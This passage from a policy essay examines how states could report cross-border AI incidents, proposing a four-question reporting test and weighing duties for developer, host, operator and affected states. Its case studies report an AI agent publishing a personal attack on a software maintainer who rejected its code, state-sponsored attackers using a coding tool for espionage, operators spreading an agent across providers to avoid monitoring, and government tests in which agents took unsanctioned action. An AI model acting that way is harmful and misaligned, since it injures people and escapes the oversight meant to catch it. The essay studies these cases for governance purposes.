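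The closest proposal in structure is an undated memo, *Incident reporting*, which would have governments report serious AI incidents within 48 hours through national points of contact. The triggers are death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour. These thresholds are easy to apply, but $200,000 is very low for a report between governments. The duty is also narrow, because an AI system must have caused the harm.

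Other plans are voluntary or involve only two countries. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses across borders, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). The pilot would start with common categories and a secure way to report. A month earlier, the United States proposed an alert system in talks with China, according to OffSeq's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

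*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* draws partly on public health but recommends a channel for those two countries alone, because they lead in AI. Two governments can set up a channel much faster than 197 can agree on a treaty. But countries such as Kenya or Portugal would learn nothing through a bilateral channel, and it may go unused when relations are worst. The paper notes that China left a military hotline dormant during disputes in 2022 and 2023.

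### A four-question test for AI events

The following test is an illustration that no government or organisation has proposed. It adapts the health instrument to harm that the Health Regulations do not cover. An event would be any occurrence, whatever its cause, that seriously harms or could seriously harm people, property or essential services through a computer system. For a continuing harm, the event would be a rise above the tolerance.

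States would always report the three dangers in Gomez and colleagues' third criterion: expert help from AI with a weapon of mass destruction, the uncontained theft of a dangerous model, and an AI system that its developer cannot stop. Governments would usually learn of these from companies, so this part of the duty would depend on national laws that require companies to tell the government. For any other event, officials would ask four questions and report it if at least two answers were "yes".

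| Main question | Examples that support a "yes" |
|---|---|
| **Is the harm serious, or could it soon become serious?** | People have died. An essential service has failed for hours. Many small harms have the same cause. |
| **Is the event unusual or unexpected?** | Nobody can explain it. An AI system took part, or may have. |
| **Is there a significant risk of spread to other states?** | Similar events have begun abroad. A harmful program is still running and can reach foreign computers. |
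| **Is there a significant risk that other states will restrict a service or product?** | Foreign regulators have opened investigations. Governments have blocked the same service before. |

AI appears only as an example under the second question, much as an unusual source does in the health instrument. Officials could answer "yes" to that question because they suspect AI or because they don't know what happened, and they could report an event that didn't involve AI if it met the test on other grounds. The examples under the third question require signs that the harm itself is spreading. If it were enough that people abroad use the same AI model, almost any failure of a popular chatbot would count as a risk of spread.

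| Event | Serious? | Unusual? | Risk of spread? | Risk of restrictions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital loses its records for no known reason and a patient dies | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Report |
| The CrowdStrike update, in one affected country | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Report |
| The Grok images | Yes, taken together | Yes, because of the scale | Yes | Yes | Report |
| The breach of Hugging Face | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if the models could still reach computers abroad | Unclear | Report if the models were still active |
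| Anthropic's test model files visa forms | No | Yes | No known sign | No known sign | No report yet |
| Signs of psychosis among chatbot users stay at their usual rate | – | – | – | – | Not an event |

The government would have to report the hospital's loss straight away, whereas under a narrow duty it could wait for the investigation.

Ordinary ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money, shows the drawback. An attack that closes a hospital is serious, and similar attacks are usually under way in other countries, so it would pass the test even though officials everywhere know the pattern well. States could accept a large number of very short reports, as long as some organisation had the staff to read them. They could instead exclude familiar kinds of attack, but then an autonomous system that used a familiar method might go unreported until someone noticed that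 no person was directing it.

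## Which state is the one where an AI system acts, and could it do what the duty asks?

Under the Health Regulations, it is usually easy to tell which government must apply the test, because the patient is in a hospital in one country. An autonomous system may have no single location of this kind. Its actions may involve the operator's state, from which someone gives the system its instructions, as well as the developer, host and affected states.

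### How the law places an act that crosses a border

Criminal lawyers have long dealt with acts that begin in one country and end in another. If someone fires a gun across a border, the state where the shooter stands can prosecute because the act began there (subjective territoriality), and the state where the bullet lands can prosecute because it ended there (objective territoriality). Some states go further and claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad because of its effects at home, for instance when foreign companies meet abroad to fix the price of goods they sell in the state claiming jurisdiction. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (2024), a study from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, discusses all three as grounds for applying a state's law online.

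In the best-known case, the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship in international waters in 1926, killing eight people on the Turkish ship. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice allowed this in 1927 because it treated the Turkish ship like Turkish territory, and the deaths had happened there. Later treaties reversed the result for collisions, but states still use the reasoning that a state can prosecute an act whose effects occur on its territory. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires each party to establish jurisdiction over computer crimes committed on its territory. According to its explanatory report, this includes attacks from abroad on computers in the country.

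These rules let several states claim jurisdiction over the same act. That is a problem for a defendant who faces two trials, but two reports of the same AI event do little harm, so the duty to report need not be limited to a single state.

The law is much stricter about enforcement. A state may apply its criminal law to someone abroad, but it may not send its police there without the other state's consent. UNODC, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, explains in a teaching module that unauthorised access to computers in another country violates that country's sovereignty, even if investigators are trying to trace or stop a cyberattack. An affected state may therefore be entitled to prosecute the person behind a harmful system but not to switch off a server abroad.

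*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the similar question of which country's law an AI system should obey. Its options include the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, or where the people it affects are, and the law of its developer's or deployer's jurisdiction. It also asks whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among them. For a duty between states, the treaty would have to make that choice.

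| "On its territory" means | The duty arises when | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the developer is** | A company established there built the system | The system may combine several companies' models, or nobody may know who built it |
| **Where the computers are** | The system runs on machines there | A customer can rent machines in several states and move the work between them |
| **Where the operator is** | Someone there directs the system | The operator may be anonymous, and the system may act for days without new instructions |
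| **Where the harm is** | People, property or services there suffer | One event may reach many states, and some may not notice |

The Health Regulations mostly, but not entirely, assign duties by where harm occurs. For instance, a contaminated batch in a warehouse is an event in the country that stores it. By the same reasoning, a program attacking foreign hospitals from a data centre is also an event in the host state, and the theft of a model is an event in the state where it was stolen. A territorial duty for AI can therefore bind host and developer states for dangers within their territory, but not for everything their companies have built.

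AI rules would need a separate test for where harm occurs. If a Kenyan hospital keeps its records in an Irish data centre, a system that deletes them damages files in Ireland and endangers patients in Kenya. Kenya should count as the affected state, because its doctors will notice first and its patients need protection. Harm to a reputation is harder to place, since people can read an article anywhere. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the victim of a defamatory web page could sue for all the damage in the member state where they have their "centre of interests", which is usually where they live. A reporting rule could use the same test to decide which state is affected.

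### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the activity with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used the tool to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few attempts succeeded. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion, while the AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

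Anthropic took ten days to map the operation's extent. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the operation.

| Rule | State that would have had to report | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer state** | The United States | The accounts, the methods and most of the targets within days, if Anthropic passed them on |
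| **Host state** | The states with the computers that ran Claude or the attackers' own software, which Anthropic did not name | That a customer was using the machines, but probably little about the purpose |
| **Operator's state** | China, if Anthropic's attribution is right | Potentially everything, with a strong reason to say nothing |
| **Affected state** | Each state with one of the thirty or so targets | That someone had tried to break in, if the target noticed, but probably not that AI did most of the work |

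The developer rule does best here by a wide margin. The United States could have learned from Anthropic that attempts in different countries belonged to one campaign, while each affected government could see at most its own part. Spies also try not to disrupt the systems they enter, so a victim may find nothing wrong for months. Officials in an affected state might have treated a failed break-in as routine and answered "no" to all four questions in the test. American officials with Anthropic's findings could have answered "yes" to the questions about unusualness and spread, and two "yes" answers are enough for a report.

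If states had a duty to warn each other within 24 hours, all the affected governments could have heard in September. Some may have heard then anyway, from Anthropic or the organisations it contacted, but others may not have heard until the announcement in November.

The good result depended on the attackers using a commercial service whose owner, Anthropic, was watching for misuse. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of its own model. Krebs on Security (2026) describes another attack, which Amazon's cloud business made public in February 2026, in which a Russian-speaking attacker used several commercial AI services. Each service could see only the requests sent to it. If attackers run an openly released model on their own machines, no AI company can see what they ask it to do.

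### The coding agent and the volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer and a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python package for drawing charts. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* recounts that in February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun, because contributions had to come from people. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name.

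At first nobody knew who was running the agent. The operator later came forward, but anonymously. Shambaugh gives the operator's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The agent ran on a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. The operator switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and mostly gave it instructions only a few words long. The operator let the agent run for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

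| Rule | State that would have had to report | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer state** | Possibly several, since several companies supplied models | A fragment of the agent's activity each, and no outsider knew which companies to ask |
| **Host state** | The state with the computer that ran the agent, which is not public, and arguably the United States, home of GitHub, the code-sharing site the agent used | Little in the first case, and the account's activity on the site in the second |
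| **Operator's state** | Not public, although Shambaugh found some clues | Nothing until the operator came forward |
| **Affected state** | The state where Shambaugh lives | Almost everything visible, on the same day |

The developer rule does not work in this case, but the affected state had a victim who could explain exactly what had happened. Probably no state would have had to report the attack. Although it was unusual, an insult to one person falls short of the serious harm the test requires, and there was no sign that the agent was attacking people elsewhere. The case still matters because an agent with the same setup could have deleted a hospital's records, and outsiders would have had just as little idea whom to contact.

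Even the victim, Shambaugh, could not be sure that an AI had acted alone. An earlier post on The Shamblog shows that the attack came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which he considers good evidence of autonomy. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh put the chance that the agent wrote the post on its own initiative at 75%, that the operator directed it at 20%, and that a person was pretending to be an AI at 5%. A government under a narrow duty would have had to decide whether 75% was enough, a question that would not have arisen under a broad duty.

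Shambaugh was also an unusually well-prepared target. He had been experimenting with similar tools, so he recognised the author as an agent rather than an obsessive person who might come to his house. He had the time and skill to publish a reply that day. He expects that "the next thousand people won't be ready". A less expert victim might tell the police that a stranger was harassing them, and the police would record it that way.

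### When nobody can reach the developer

Outsiders could not identify the coding agent's developer. Even when the developer is known, open release can leave the developer state unable to warn others, because the company cannot see what copies of its model do. Shambaugh points out that the big laboratories' safeguards do not help with open models on personal computers. The developer state could still explain how the model works.

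The developer state may also refuse to join. A treaty that bound only developer states would achieve little without the United States and China, but a territorial agreement could be useful even if neither joined. If forty other states joined, each would hear about serious harm in the other thirty-nine, whoever had built the system. That should appeal to the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study, which cannot license or tax the companies that build the leading models.

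A territorial duty also relies less on a government's willingness to expose its own industry. A developer state that reports a dangerous model may hurt one of its most valuable companies. An affected state has its own reasons to stay silent, such as not wanting to look vulnerable, but it usually has no reason to protect a foreign company.

### Early signs, missing skills and the off switch

The best argument for a duty on developer states is that it could bring earlier warning. Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry" in which, before harm occurs, almost all the warning signs are visible only to AI developers, who have the least institutional incentive to report them.

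A territorial duty on affected states does not solve this problem well, because those states cannot report harm that has not reached them. They can try to find signs earlier by testing models themselves. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed nineteen cases in ten test runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The UK has no developer of the most capable models, so its example shows that a state can find early signs without one. But this requires specialist staff and access to the models, and few states have both.

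Companies can give some warnings before any event occurs. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the EU's code of practice has developers estimate when they might build models that exceed their highest risk tier, so that authorities can plan. An affected state could not produce that estimate itself.

Many affected states also lack the skills to recognise an AI event. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rated 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. Sixteen had relatively stable arrangements for identifying and monitoring AI risks, but only six had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and seven for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises. About 40% had them for emergency response. The sample included thirteen high-income countries and only three with lower-middle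 or low incomes, so the worldwide picture is presumably worse. The ratings also depend on what governments publish, so they can overrate a country that has a good strategy document but no staff to carry it out.

The shortage of skills is a weaker objection to a broad duty than to a narrow one. Officials can see without AI expertise that three hospitals have lost their records and nobody can explain why, though they need that expertise afterwards to find the cause and stop it. Richer states can pay for training and response teams, but this funding wouldn't help a state get records that a foreign company refuses to hand over. Experience in health also suggests progress would be slow, since many states still rate themselves poorly on chemical and radiation emergencies almost two decades after the Regulations took effect.

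The remaining objection is that an affected state cannot correct or withdraw a foreign company's model. It can only reduce the harm by disconnecting its own damaged systems, blocking a service within its borders and warning others.

Host states can do more. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out how governments could respond if AI systems operated outside anyone's control and regaining control were extremely costly. Responders would contain the incident by acting on the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots that the systems depend on. All of these are on some state's territory, and ordinarily only that state may lawfully order a shutdown. For accidental failures, such as many systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. States could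 install these in advance with fairly little political difficulty.

Shutting down infrastructure can do a great deal of damage, because a power cut that stops a data centre may also endanger people on life support. It may also fail to stop a system that runs in ten countries if only nine of them act. Gruetzemacher expects that a global response would require states either to coordinate or to violate other states' sovereignty, but leaves the geopolitics aside.

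Much of the planning so far takes one government's point of view. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a crisis exercise four times with a simulated committee of the US National Security Council. Such an exercise can improve American decisions, but it cannot show whether another government would agree to close a data centre if the US asked.

A host state may refuse to cooperate. *Scenario 05* of the International cyber law: interactive toolkit describes a hypothetical case in which harmful cyber operations from one state target private organisations in another. The victims' government investigates, but the other state does not cooperate. The government's legal options are uncertain because entering the other state's computers could be unlawful. A binding duty on host states would at least make the refusal a breach that the affected state could cite.

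Containment is also only temporary. Gruetzemacher warns that if responders restore the network before removing the threat, the situation reverts to what it was. For a commercial model, the developer usually has to make the correction, and it can suspend the service for every customer at once. The developer state is then the only state with real power over the system. The developer of an openly released model cannot do this, because it cannot recall the copies, so the host states are the best available substitute.

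Finding the operator is harder still when that person is abroad. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) examines a Chinese system for tying agents to the people responsible for them, and notes that no agreements exist for recognising such identities across borders. It also argues that a state with a strong rule of law must not honour tracing requests from a state without it, unless the requesting state offers equivalent due process. That condition is a sensible protection for dissidents, but it means a duty to trace operators would work mainly between states that already trust each other's courts.

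### What a government could keep secret

States may be less willing to report security incidents than outbreaks. A report can reveal that a ministry's defences are weak, or that its spies were watching the attackers. Reporting also carries a danger that health officials rarely face, because attackers can read the report. If a state announces that a certain hospital system has an uncorrected flaw, other criminals may use it.

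The Health Regulations avoid part of this problem by requiring health information but not information about suspects or intelligence. An AI duty could likewise require states to report an attack's effects, when it happened, the type of system affected and any technical signs that would help others recognise the same attack. States would not have to name the victim or the suspects, or reveal how they found out. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign suggests this could work, because it is a useful warning even though it names none of the targets.

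States would also need a rule for when to share technical details. Cybersecurity researchers often tell a software company about a flaw privately and wait for a fix before they publish. States could similarly send technical details first to the governments that need them, and share them more widely once a fix is available, but they would still have to send the first message on time.

A general exception for national security, like those in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, would probably defeat the duty to report, because a government could claim it for almost any serious attack on its networks. A better rule would exempt sensitive details but still require states to report that something happened. Even then, no wording is likely to make a state report its own spying, or to stop a state that has caught a spy from choosing to keep watching instead of reporting.

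### Who should pay?

A territorial duty requires a state without AI companies to run a reporting office because of products it did not build and may earn nothing from. Poor states can object to disease reporting on the same grounds, since an infected traveller may arrive from anywhere. The objection is stronger for AI because a commercial model, unlike a virus, has an owner with revenue. Schwab and colleagues cite the writer Anton Leicht's argument that states without a leading developer bear AI's disruptive effects but get few of its gains.

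The fair response depends on the task. A first message of a few lines takes little work, and the state that sends it benefits when other states do the same. Investigating the cause and repairing the damage can be expensive. Developer states could bear more of that expense by lending experts, making their companies answer technical questions from affected states, and paying into a fund. Compensation for victims belongs in liability law, because a report that also served as a claim for damages would arrive late and full of legal language.

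Voluntary funds tend to fall short. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer offers a firmer model, since it recognises that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations depends on the promised financial help. An AI agreement could likewise make the duty to build expensive capacities conditional on funding. The duty to send the first message would have to be unconditional, because otherwise a government could use an unpaid grant as an excuse for not reporting. The weakness of this model is that the states with the most AI companies would have to agree to pay, and they have the least to gain from reports about their own products.

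### A duty for each state

The two cases favour opposite rules, so choosing between them would be a mistake. The World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibility according to each actor's actual control over models and applications, its access to information and its ability to respond. Annex 13 does much the same for air accidents. Applied to states, the idea could look like this:

| State | What triggers its duty | What it must do |
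|---|---|---|
| **Affected state** | Harm on its territory that meets the four-question test, whatever the cause | Report within 24 hours of its assessment, preserve evidence, warn its own public and send updates |
| **Host state** | Knowledge that a harmful system is running on its territory, or a credible request from another state | Have the computer provider preserve records and identify the customer, disconnect the system where this is feasible and proportionate, and report the result |
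| **Operator's state** | Evidence that someone on its territory is directing the system | Find the person, order them to stop and report the result, with safeguards against political misuse |
| **Developer state** | A company's report of a danger that states must always report or of serious misuse abroad, or a request from an affected state | Warn the states at risk within 24 hours, supply technical help, and require the company to correct or suspend the system where it can |

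The affected state must report without waiting for the others, and each of the other states must report even if another already has. A central office would have to compare the reports, as WHO does for outbreaks. Developer states would also depend on national reporting laws, such as the 24-hour rule that Ortega proposes.

Suppose two hospitals in Kenya lose their records on a Monday and nobody knows why. Kenya reports this on Tuesday. The central office notices that Portugal has described the same failure, and technicians in both countries trace the traffic to a rented server in Singapore. Singapore has the server's owner preserve its logs and disconnect it. The logs show that a program on it was sending requests to an American company's model, so the United States asks the company to close the account and look for others like it. The company finds a third target, a hospital in Chile, and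 the United States warns Chile before the hospital loses anything.

If the program had used an openly released model, the last step would have failed. Kenya, Portugal and Singapore could still have acted, but Chile would have had to rely on their description of the attack. If Singapore had stayed outside the agreement, the server might have kept running, although Kenya's report would still have warned Portugal and Chile. A scheme like this loses some of its value whenever a state doesn't take part, but a purely developer-based duty can lose all of its value at once.

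The duty would leave several dangers uncovered. Espionage that nobody detects would not trigger it in the affected state, and neither would a chatbot that slowly changes what people believe. If China or the United States stayed out, other states would lose most of the early warnings about models built there. If a system ran on thousands of home computers across dozens of states, each state would host only a small piece, and possibly none would find its piece. Governments would probably keep their own military systems out of the agreement, so a state harmed by one could report the damage but could not expect help from the state that sent it.
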